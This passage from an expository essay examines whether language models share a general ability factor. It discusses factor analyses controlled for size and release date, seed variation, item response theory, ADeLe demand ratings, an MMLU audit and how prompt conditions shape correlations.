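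VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five statements that seem to reflect a single factor. Their result doesn't require an intervention, so they could use a later outcome, death within four years. In an earlier analysis, people who agreed more with any one of four statements were less likely to die, with risk ratios of 0.72 to 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, almost no difference.

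A test on data from 12,135 people rejected the hypothesis that one underlying quantity accounted for all five relationships with mortality. The test statistic was 57, whereas a value of about 4 would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The scale can still be a useful summary, but its good fit to a one-factor model did not show that there was a single cause behind it.

Geneticists use a related test, QSNP, to check whether a genetic variant affects several traits only through a common factor. *GWAS meta-analysis of over 29,000 people with epilepsy identifies 26 risk loci* describes the method.

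### What would make the test convincing

The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to this test because their loadings are so similar. With the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found, a fall of half a standard deviation in the factor would lower scores by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations, which would be hard to distinguish from a uniform drop of 0.43. Ilić and Gignac's loadings went as low as 0.64, which helps a little, but a good test would include tasks with much lower loadings.

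Researchers would have to measure performance on those tasks very precisely, because dividing by a small loading magnifies any error. An error of 0.15 in the size of a drop becomes 0.17 when divided by a loading of 0.9, but 0.38 when divided by a loading of 0.4.

The damage also has to be small and limited to part of the model. In the example of four overlapping components, damaging one would lower three scores and leave the fourth unchanged, so the model would fail the test. Damaging all four equally would lower every score by the same amount, and the model would pass even though it has no bottleneck.

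A model so severely damaged that it can only guess falls to chance on every test, so its drop on each test depends on how far above chance it started and no longer follows the loadings.

The mechanism view predicts only that some lesion will pass the three tests, so one failed lesion would not refute it. The researchers might have damaged the wrong place, or damaged something else along with the mechanism. But if they try thousands of lesions, a few may pass by luck, especially with so few tests. They would therefore need to check any promising lesion on tasks they had not used to find it.

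VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that passing many such tests would be evidence for a single underlying cause, but not proof. For language models, the evidence would be stronger if researchers found a corresponding part in several models and lesioning that part passed the tests in each one.

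## Whether the factor survives when scale and date are held constant

If scale is the only outside cause of the general factor, and improves each ability separately, the factor should disappear among models of equal scale. Researchers rarely have enough equal-sized models to check this directly, so they usually estimate how scores rise with size or release date, subtract that trend, and correlate the residuals. In most of these analyses, the factor weakens but remains.

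### An early sample of 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first empirical study of how language models' abilities are structured. Their 29 models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, and the correlations between the 27 tasks averaged 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text).

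The three factors correlated with each other, and also with the logarithm of parameter count: 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. From these figures we can calculate partial correlations, which estimate how two variables *x* and *y* would correlate if size, *s*, were the same for every model:

*partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xs·r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))*

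For comprehension and reasoning, this gives (0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51)/√(0.51 × 0.74), or 0.25.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | At equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Size therefore accounts for most of what the three factors had in common, as the scale view predicts. But with only 29 models, the margins of error are wide, and even the original 0.22 was not clearly different from zero.

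### Putting size into the factor model

Kearns's sample of 4,395 models, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, was much larger. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" with two levels:

*capability = weight × log(parameters) + deviation*

*score = loadings × capabilities + remainder*

Size affects the capabilities, which affect the scores. The deviation lets two models of the same size differ in a capability, and the remainder accounts for whatever is specific to a task. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. On a task with two options, for example, a score of 75 percent becomes zero because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

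This model split the dominant factor in two, and Kearns concludes that the factor was an illusory stand-in for size. But a version without size gave almost the same split. The structured model also doesn't hold size constant, because its capabilities still include the effect of size, which explained between 38 and 55 percent of the variation in the three largest capabilities. The factors could also correlate with each other, so replacing one factor with two doesn't show that the tasks share nothing general.

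A simpler step in the same thesis is a better test. Kearns fitted a curve of score against parameter count for each task, subtracted it, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The variance explained by the first component fell from the equivalent of 11.70 of the 19 tasks to 9.34.

These numbers suggest that about half of the dominant factor reflected model size. Suppose one factor accounts for 64 percent of the variance on every task, so every pair of tasks correlates at 0.64. If we remove the 47 percent of the factor's variance that size explained, the shared variance falls from 0.64 to 0.34, while the variance specific to each task stays at 0.36. The correlation becomes 0.34/0.70, or 0.49, almost exactly what Kearns found.

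Some of the other half may still be due to scale, because parameter count doesn't capture how much text a model was trained on, and this can differ greatly between two models with the same number of parameters.

### Removing the trend over time

Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, so he used release dates instead and fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks by date. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the lines accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance. The residuals measure how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date.

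Among the 19 models with complete scores, all ten correlations between residuals were positive. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. Krakauer reports that the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but he also gives 0.82 as the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. With five benchmarks that contribute almost equally, a first component of 90 percent requires an average correlation of about 0.87, since (1 + 4 × 0.87)/5 is about 0.90. The same formula gives 77 percent for an average of 0.71, so the average probably fell from about 0.87 to 0.71.

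The drop from 90 to 77 percent also understates the effect of date, because the two figures are shares of different totals. If date accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variance on average, removing it left about 40 percent. The first component explains 77 percent of that remainder, or about 31 percent of the original variance, compared with 90 percent before. Removing the date trend therefore removed about two thirds of the general component.

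Removing a trend over time still leaves differences due to scale, because developers often release a large and a small model on the same day. Krakauer also notes that progress sped up around the middle of 2024. A straight-line trend misses this change, and if all the benchmarks share it, their residuals will correlate. Kearns, by contrast, allowed for size but not date.

Krakauer also ran separate analyses of models from four periods, using four benchmarks:

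| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that models became more specialised, although he accepts that the last period, with four models, has too few to test this. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component exceeded 64 percent in one case out of 20, and this would happen more often with four models.

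The two middle periods are more informative. On the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92 to 77 percent. A narrower range of models in the later period could explain this fall without any specialisation. The earlier period lasted 13 months and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, while the later period lasted about six months. Krakauer argues that time can't explain the fall because models from the same period are only a few months apart, but 13 months was long enough for his own trend line for MATH to rise by more than 30 points. The finding that one factor was statistically significant in both periods is more secure.

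### Thousands of entries, far fewer independent models

Hardy and colleagues used the same public leaderboard as Kearns but analysed answers to individual questions. They measured how consistently scores rise with size by dividing the squared slope by the sum of the squared slope and its variance. A ratio of 1 means the slope never varies. The ratio was 0.97 for the general factor but only 0.53 for raw benchmark scores, where the slope depended heavily on the benchmark and on who had submitted the model. The general factor therefore follows size more dependably than the raw scores do. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the factor would remain among models of equal size.

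They also warn about "pseudo-replication", which is counting near copies as independent cases. Many of the leaderboard's entries are fine-tunes (slightly retrained copies) of a few base models, or merges, which combine the parameters of several models.

Suppose one base model scores 60 in both mathematics and law, and another scores 40 in both. People upload 100 fine-tunes of each, whose scores vary around those of the base model with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each subject. Across the 200 entries, scores in the two subjects correlate at 100/125, or 0.80. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.05, but it assumes 200 independent cases, and this sample effectively has two, the base models. If one base model had scored 60 in mathematics and 40 in law, and the other the reverse, the correlation would have been −0.80 with the same margin.

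Kearns removed only entries with incomplete results and kept near copies, so the sample of 4,395 contains far fewer independent models than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac had removed many near copies from a similar list. Hardy and colleagues reduce this problem by accounting for similarity among models from the same contributor. Contributors accounted for about 9 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 4 percent for the models' architecture.

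The general factor that Hardy and colleagues found may also be exaggerated. Their factor model has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and models of this kind tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Hardy and colleagues point out that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

### Models that differ only by chance

A cleaner comparison would use models with the same design, size and training data but different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. If scores on different tasks correlated across such models, scale, data and date could not be the reason.

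A brief search found no study that runs a factor analysis of many tasks across seeds. Existing seed studies suggest this would be difficult, because models trained with different seeds perform almost the same. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of small language models and reports that performance was largely stable from seed to seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

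In the largest experiment, described in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and divided the test pictures into two halves. After full training, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the variance in real quality between runs was 20 times smaller than the variance in their test scores, with the rest due to luck with particular pictures. If scores on two halves of one test barely correlate, a general factor across different tests is unlikely.

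In runs that stopped early, by contrast, a seed that did well on one half tended to do well on the other too. Seeds can also affect some properties of fully trained networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how often one can prove that small changes to a picture will not alter a classifier's answer. This rate varied enormously between ten seeds, and the seeds' results on different datasets correlated at 0.96 in one comparison and 0.46 in another.

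*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds for fine-tuning language models and found that none was best across tasks. This is weak evidence against a general factor, because researchers usually fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task, and two copies with the same seed needn't have any strength in common.

Even if no general factor appeared across seeds, a mechanism that hardly varies between them could still exist, as with repeated tests of one person. Finding a general factor would be more informative.

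Models within one family, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, share much of their training data and methods but differ in size. Comparing them therefore reduces the influence of data quality but not that of scale. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) studies how abilities transfer between languages. It calculates correlations within families and also controls for parameter count, because families differ in both architecture and training data. The search found no similar analysis of a broad set of ability tests.

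### Other outside causes

Besides data quality, the correlation that remains at equal size could come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Hardy and colleagues found that, after allowing for size, merged models were 0.54 higher on the general factor than models with no post-training. Getting the same increase from size alone would take about three times as many parameters. The leaderboard's labels are unreliable and the comparison is observational, but it shows how large such differences can be.

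However, post-training doesn't improve every ability. Among the models Burnell and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that a chat format was associated with much better instruction following, but worse performance on long reasoning puzzles, than the general factor would predict. Influences like these weaken a general factor, so controlling for them could strengthen the remaining correlations.

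Uneven preparation for tests can have the same effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings disagreed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much better after every model had received the same brief training on each test. Some models had apparently been more familiar with one test than the other, which hid part of the agreement.

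### When the control removes the mechanism

If the factor disappeared among models of equal size, that wouldn't refute the mechanism view either. Controlling for size may also remove the mechanism's effect, a mistake statisticians call over-control.

Suppose a mechanism accounts for 80 percent of the variance on two tests, and the rest is specific to each test. The correlation at equal size depends on how closely the mechanism's quality follows size:

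| Share of the mechanism's variance explained by size | Correlation at equal size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 |

Both tests depend on the mechanism to the same extent in every row. The low partial correlations in the sample of 29 models are therefore compatible with a unified mechanism whose quality depends mostly on size. Controlling for release date raises the same problem, because developers may have improved a general mechanism from year to year.

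Over-control is even more likely when the control variable is itself a test score. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests a language model at several points during fine-tuning and correlates its scores on unfamiliar test sets, after removing whatever its score on familiar material would predict. This is a sensible way to find out whether gains on unfamiliar tests go together beyond the general improvement. It would fail as a search for a general mechanism, because such a mechanism would raise the familiar score too.

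### What a stable pattern between models means

Krakauer tests for a "mechanistic" general factor by looking for a pattern that stays the same from one period to the next, but his test removes the first component, which pushes the remaining correlations below zero. His analysis of release dates avoids this problem by leaving the first component in place. After he removed the release-date trend, GSM8K (school-level word problems) correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval (short programming tasks), and MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.47. The division between step-by-step execution and harder reasoning may therefore be real, although the evidence comes from 19 models.

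After Krakauer removed each period's first component, the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed about the same, at −0.74 in one period and −0.77 in the next, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. He concludes that the broad division is mechanistic and that the finer links depend on which models are in the sample.

But a division can be stable because developers' habits are stable. Suppose the company with ten sealed modules has several competitors that build their models the same way. Some always spend more of their budget on the modules for school mathematics and programming, and others on those for competition mathematics and science. The same two clusters would appear in every period, although no module was connected to another. And if developers changed their priorities, the clusters would change even if every model's internal organisation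 stayed the same.

The data from both periods cover only differences between models, so adding more periods would not solve this problem. To call the execution cluster mechanistic, researchers would have to show that GSM8K and HumanEval depend on some of the same parts within a single model.

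## What one model's successes and failures across items show

A benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, called items. We may learn more about a model from which items it gets right and wrong than from its average. But whether an analysis of items describes a single model depends on how the researchers measure difficulty.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

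*chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent. More elaborate versions let items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones (their discrimination) and allow for lucky guesses.

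The formula describes one model and one item, but researchers need many models to use it. If they test only one model, they have a single response to each item, and a failure could mean either that the item is hard or that the model is weak. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Researchers usually set zero at the average ability of the models in the sample. An ability of 1 then means one unit above that average, so the scale still measures differences between models.

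Estimating more abilities doesn't change this. *Beyond Scores* (2026) gives each model a profile of 35 mathematical abilities, but calculates the profiles from the results of 41 models.

An item's difficulty can also change with the language it is written in. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The rank correlation between item difficulties in two languages averaged only 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian.

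### Rating what an item demands

Researchers can avoid this dependence on other models by rating what each item requires. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") applies this approach to language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

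The levels are defined relative to people, not other models. Zhou and colleagues intended level 3, for example, to mean that a group of 1,000 people has at least a 95 percent chance of including someone who gets the item right. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect).

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale and calculate the share that the model gets right at each level. They leave out any item with a higher level on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason. They then fit a curve, which has roughly this form:

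*chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))*

The constant *k* sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3, based on the 3,785 items that remained. If *k* were 1, it would get 79 percent of items right at level 3 and 33 percent at level 5.

An ability measured this way depends less on the choice of items than an average score does. Llama averaged 62 percent on these items. Zhou and colleagues note that repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower that average to below 40 percent but leave the measured ability at 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, notes that one model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another because the tests make different demands.

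Zhou and colleagues drew such profiles for 15 models. Abilities that involve knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better in logic and in modelling other minds, although only about 300 items tested the latter. The abilities therefore don't all depend on the same factors, which counts against the idea that models differ in only one respect.

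### How well the ratings predict new items

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only the item ratings and that model's own results. They measured the predictors' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that an item the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question.

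| Items to predict | From demand ratings | From question text |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. The ratings did better on unfamiliar material, which suggests they capture something general about what makes an item hard. Microsoft reports about 88 percent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure is probably the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models in the preprint, rather than the share of correct predictions.

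Ratings can predict a model's successes and failures well without identifying the processes inside it. Zhou and colleagues found that a predictor with only three ratings (how unusual the task is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess) still did fairly well, and none of these is an ability such as reasoning.

A success rate of 50 percent at level 4 is also ambiguous. The model might have an even chance on every item at that level, or it might always pass half of them and always fail the rest. In the second case, something the ratings leave out determines which ones it passes.

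### The audit of MMLU

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined about 14 million answers from 1,000 models to the 14,042 items of MMLU. They split the subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the rest, as the benchmark's designers had. They then used item response theory to estimate each model's ability in each part. The latent correlation between the two abilities, which allows for measurement error, was 0.965.

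Paquin and Jain conclude that the two parts do not measure a single interchangeable ability, since the correlation was clearly below 1. But when they predicted about 700,000 held-out answers, using two abilities instead of one raised the probability assigned to the actual answer by only about 0.03 percent on average. Many of the 1,000 models were also closely related, with only 50 combinations of base family and size among them.

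They then tested whether the same features of the text make items hard in STEM and in other subjects. Nine features, such as sentence structure and the number of reasoning steps, accounted for about 7 percent of the variance in difficulty in STEM and 4 percent elsewhere. The clearest contrast was in how difficulty varied with the share of words that belong to names of people, places and other entities. In STEM, a one standard deviation increase in this share went with a 0.14 standard deviation increase in difficulty, while in other subjects it made practically no difference. Of the nine contrasts, only this one passed the strictest test, which allowed for similarities between items in the same subject.

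Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but help a model recall facts elsewhere. The recall explanation is doubtful, because if names helped with recall, items with more names should have been easier, and they were not. Their broader claim that MMLU mainly tests factual retrieval depends on treating the non-STEM subjects as tests of recall. They admit this division is imperfect, since College Biology requires a lot of recall, while Formal Logic, which counts as non-STEM, requires reasoning.

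An item's difficulty also depended on which models took the test. Difficulties estimated from 99 early models correlated at 0.832 with those estimated from 606 recent ones. The correlation would have been about 0.967 if the two sets had differed only through measurement error.

### Why both findings can be true

A near-perfect correlation between models is compatible with completely different sources of difficulty. The correlation compares models' abilities in two subjects, while the analysis of difficulty compares items within each subject. In this invented example, physics items become harder with more reasoning steps, and history items become harder with more obscure facts:

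| Item | Steps | Obscurity | Weak model | Average model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Physics 2 | 3 | 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| History 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| History 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The weak model averages 31 percent in both subjects, the average model 50 percent, and the strong model 69 percent. The correlation between the two subjects' scores across models is therefore 1, even though the features that make a physics item hard make a history item easy.

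These numbers could come from sealed modules for physics and history that developers improved together, or from a single mechanism that makes models better at both long chains of reasoning and obscure facts. The audit doesn't support one account over the other. Paquin and Jain accept that a finding about items does not prove that a single ability score is invalid for comparing models.

### From a curve to a mechanism

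A profile of demand curves describes what a model can do, but two curves in it can depend on the same mechanism. Suppose a model uses a single mechanism to keep track of intermediate results, and its success falls to 50 percent on items that need five of them. A logic item at level 3 might need three results, while a social item at level 3 needs four, because the model also has to track who believes what. If logic items always need as many results as their level, and social items always need one more, the profile will show an ability of 5 in logic and 4 in modelling other minds, even though damaging the one mechanism would lower both.

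One curve can also depend on several mechanisms. Suppose a model has separate stores of chemistry and physics facts, with an ability of 5 in chemistry, 3 in physics and a *k* of 2 in both. If half the natural science items at each level are about chemistry and half about physics, the model will get 74 percent right at level 3, 50 percent at level 4 and 26 percent at level 5. A single ability of 4 with a *k* of 1 would give almost the same results: 73, 50 and 27 percent.

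Guessing can also distort the steepness of a curve. Paquin and Jain estimated how steeply each model's success in STEM fell as items required more reasoning. Stronger models seemed to decline more steeply, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But a model that guesses on four-option questions still gets about a quarter right, so a weak model's success has less room to fall. When they simulated answers with guessing but no real link between ability and the effect of reasoning, the correlation was −0.90. In a statistical model that allowed for guessing, stronger models still declined more steeply, but the difference was much smaller. ADeLe's curves do not include a parameter for guessing, so they could have a similar problem.

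*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) presents another way to estimate one system's abilities from item demands. It warns that AI systems may solve tasks by "incredibly different internal methods and skills". Two models with identical ability profiles could therefore work quite differently inside.

### Demands that occur together

Hard items often make several demands at once. Suppose a model knows every relevant fact but can handle logic only up to level 3. If each item's knowledge level equals its logic level, the model will fail half the items at level 3 and most of those above it. Its knowledge curve will match its logic curve, so the profile will show a knowledge limit that the model doesn't have.

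ADeLe's rule for leaving out items doesn't solve this, because it removes only items with a *higher* level on another scale. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how the demands correlate in the set of items. Repeating the level-5 items therefore doesn't change a model's measured ability, but replacing them with level-5 items that make different additional demands may change it.

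Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, had the same difficulty with 19,535 items. They started with 18 abilities and dropped two because the two AI raters did not agree on them. Demands for many of the remaining 16 occurred together so often that the researchers merged the 16 into eight. Some of the eight were still hard to measure. Every item required language, for example, but 97 percent required it only at level 1 or 2.

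Prunty and colleagues fitted all the abilities at once instead of drawing separate curves. An item's chance of success depended on the gaps between the model's abilities and the item's demands, plus a constant. To check the method, they simulated 20 test-takers with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities. When each test-taker had its own constant, the method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92 with the true values) but hardly recovered the overall level (0.12). Raising every ability by one unit and lowering the constant by one unit leaves the predictions unchanged, so one test-taker's answers aren't enough to separate overall ability from the constant.

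Using the same constant for every model raised the second correlation to 0.98. However, this makes the estimate depend on other models again and assumes that the constant is the same for all of them. Prunty and colleagues also had to assume that all demands count equally. When a model does well on a demand, its data alone can't show whether it has more of the ability or that demand matters less.

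The simulation does not show how real models combine their abilities. A strength in one ability might make up for a weakness in another, or the weakest ability might limit the result. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes, but they used it both to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them. Good recovery therefore shows that the method works if real models follow the rule, but it does not show whether they do.

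Researchers could fix some of these problems by writing items that vary one demand and keep the others low, which would measure each ability more cleanly. But even a perfect profile of a frozen model has only one value for each ability, so it can't show whether two abilities would rise and fall together if the prompts or parameters changed.

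## Making a population out of one model

To see whether one model's scores on different tasks rise and fall together, researchers need many scores on each task. The COGITO study tested each person on about 100 days. People's scores vary from day to day because they sleep badly, lose interest or get better with practice. A frozen model doesn't change in these ways, so researchers have to choose what to vary.

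*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, describes a common approach, which is to treat one model as a population of answers to many different prompts. This table compares the usual ways of getting different answers from the same model:

| Method | What varies | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The random choice of words in each answer | Luck on a single test |
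| Prompt variants | The wording, format or general instructions | The same test under different conditions |
| Personas | The person the model has to imitate | An actor playing different people |

A prompt variant is useful here only if it applies to every task. For example, an instruction to answer briefly can be added to both a mathematics test and a law test. Rewording one mathematics question doesn't change the law test, so it can't make the two scores vary together.

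### Why repeated sampling is not enough

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly 70 percent of the time and a law question 60 percent of the time. Researchers ask each question 1,000 times, always in a separate call, which is a fresh request with no memory of earlier ones. They then pair the first mathematics answer with the first law answer, the second with the second, and so on. Nothing passes from one call to another, so both answers in a pair are right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The covariance is the probability that both are right minus the product of the separate probabilities:

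*covariance = 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0*

The pairing is arbitrary, so the researchers would expect the same result if they shuffled the law answers first. This would be true even if the model used exactly the same attention heads for both questions.

In a real experiment the correlation would not be exactly zero. With 100 runs, it would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. Ten tests form 45 pairs, so about two of the correlations would fall outside this range by chance.

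Researchers could link the scores by giving both tests in one conversation, so that the model reads its answers to the first test while taking the second. Careless answers on the first might then lead to careless answers on the second. But the correlation would depend on the order of the tests and on how much the model copies from its earlier text.

Separate calls to a commercial model may also share the state of the company's servers. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in its average scores, and moved them by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that when demand is high, companies may save computing power in ways that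 make answers worse, for example by using a compressed version of the model.

If a model scores lower when its servers are busy, its scores on two tests taken at the same hours could correlate for that reason. The study used only one problem, so it can't show whether this happens. Researchers can avoid this effect by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

### The condition determines the structure

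When separate calls share a condition, such as an instruction or a persona, the covariance between two tests comes entirely from differences between conditions, because the covariance within each condition is zero. If a condition has a steady effect on each test, the covariance is simple to calculate. In this invented example, the middle columns give the points a model gains when the condition increases by one standard deviation:

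| What the researchers vary | Mathematics | Law | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space for written working | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| Legal vocabulary in the instructions | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Both, independently | – | – | +1 |

Ignoring sampling noise, the mathematics and law tests correlate at 1 when only the space for working varies, and at −1 when only the vocabulary varies. When both vary, the correlation is 0.08. The model is the same in every row, so none of these figures is its true correlation between mathematics and law.

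A positive correlation wouldn't reveal a shared part either. A tight limit on answer length would cut off the working in all ten of the sealed modules described earlier, so their scores would correlate across different limits even though the modules share no parts.

The choice of conditions can also change the correlations. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes a personality study in which the correlations between traits changed when the researchers switched to a second set of personas.

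Prompts can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to what a test measures. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small models under five different personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the question and the symbols labelling the answer options. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For many questions, the changes to all four parts together accounted for more of the explained variation than the choice of persona did.

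Unfamiliar option symbols might lower a model's scores on every multiple-choice benchmark in a set. Researchers would then find a general factor across prompts, but it might reflect only how well the model handles the symbols.

### How sampling noise hides a correlation

Even if a condition affects every test in the same direction, chance variation in each score can make the correlation hard to see. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right. The variance of its score from run to run is 0.7 × 0.3/200, or 0.00105, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points. Suppose also that different prompts shift the model's expected score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that these shifts correlate at 0.8 between a mathematics test and a law test.

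In squared points, the prompts contribute a variance of 4 to each test and luck contributes 10.5. The reliability of a single run is therefore 4/14.5, or 0.28. Random error shrinks a correlation as follows:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)*

Both reliabilities are 0.28, so the true correlation of 0.8 appears as only 0.22. Averaging several runs for each prompt reduces the luck:

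| Runs per prompt | Variance from luck | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Repeated sampling is therefore still useful. It can't create a correlation between tasks, but it can uncover one that a shared condition has created.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for the variance that sampling adds to a benchmark score:

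*variance from sampling = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(n × k)*

Here *μ* is the average chance of a correct answer, *σ* is the standard deviation of that chance across questions, *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of runs. In the example, *σ* was zero. If it were 0.3, luck would add 6 squared points to the variance of a single run's score instead of 10.5, and the observed correlation would be 0.32. If the model always got the same 140 questions right and the other 60 wrong, luck would add nothing.

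Prompts affect some measures much more than others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the originality of answers, and repeated sampling for 11 percent. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4 percent and sampling for 34 percent. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. If these proportions held within each model, single answers would have a reliability of 0.78 for originality and 0.11 for the number of ideas. A true correlation of 0.8 between the two measures across prompts would then appear as about 0.23.

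Extra runs don't remove every kind of noise. One wording might happen to help on question 17 and hurt on question 40 in every run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) allows for such interactions when it splits variance between items, prompt variants and repeated runs. Making the model always choose its most probable next word doesn't remove these effects either, so researchers need more questions to average them out.

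The same work requires prompt variants to keep the answer format and the amount of reasoning constant, so that they all measure the same thing. That makes sense for estimating measurement error, but someone looking for covariance between tasks might want to vary those two things, because they are likely to affect many tasks at once.

The number of prompts matters as much as the number of runs. With only 20 prompts, two unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.4 by chance. With 100 prompts, 20 runs per prompt and ten tests of 200 questions each, a model would have to produce four million answers. This is feasible for a small model, but would take a lot of compute for a large one that writes out long reasoning.

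### What personas do to questionnaire answers

Most research on personas uses questionnaires about personality and mood. These have no right answers, so they don't measure ability, but they show what kind of correlations a population of personas produces.

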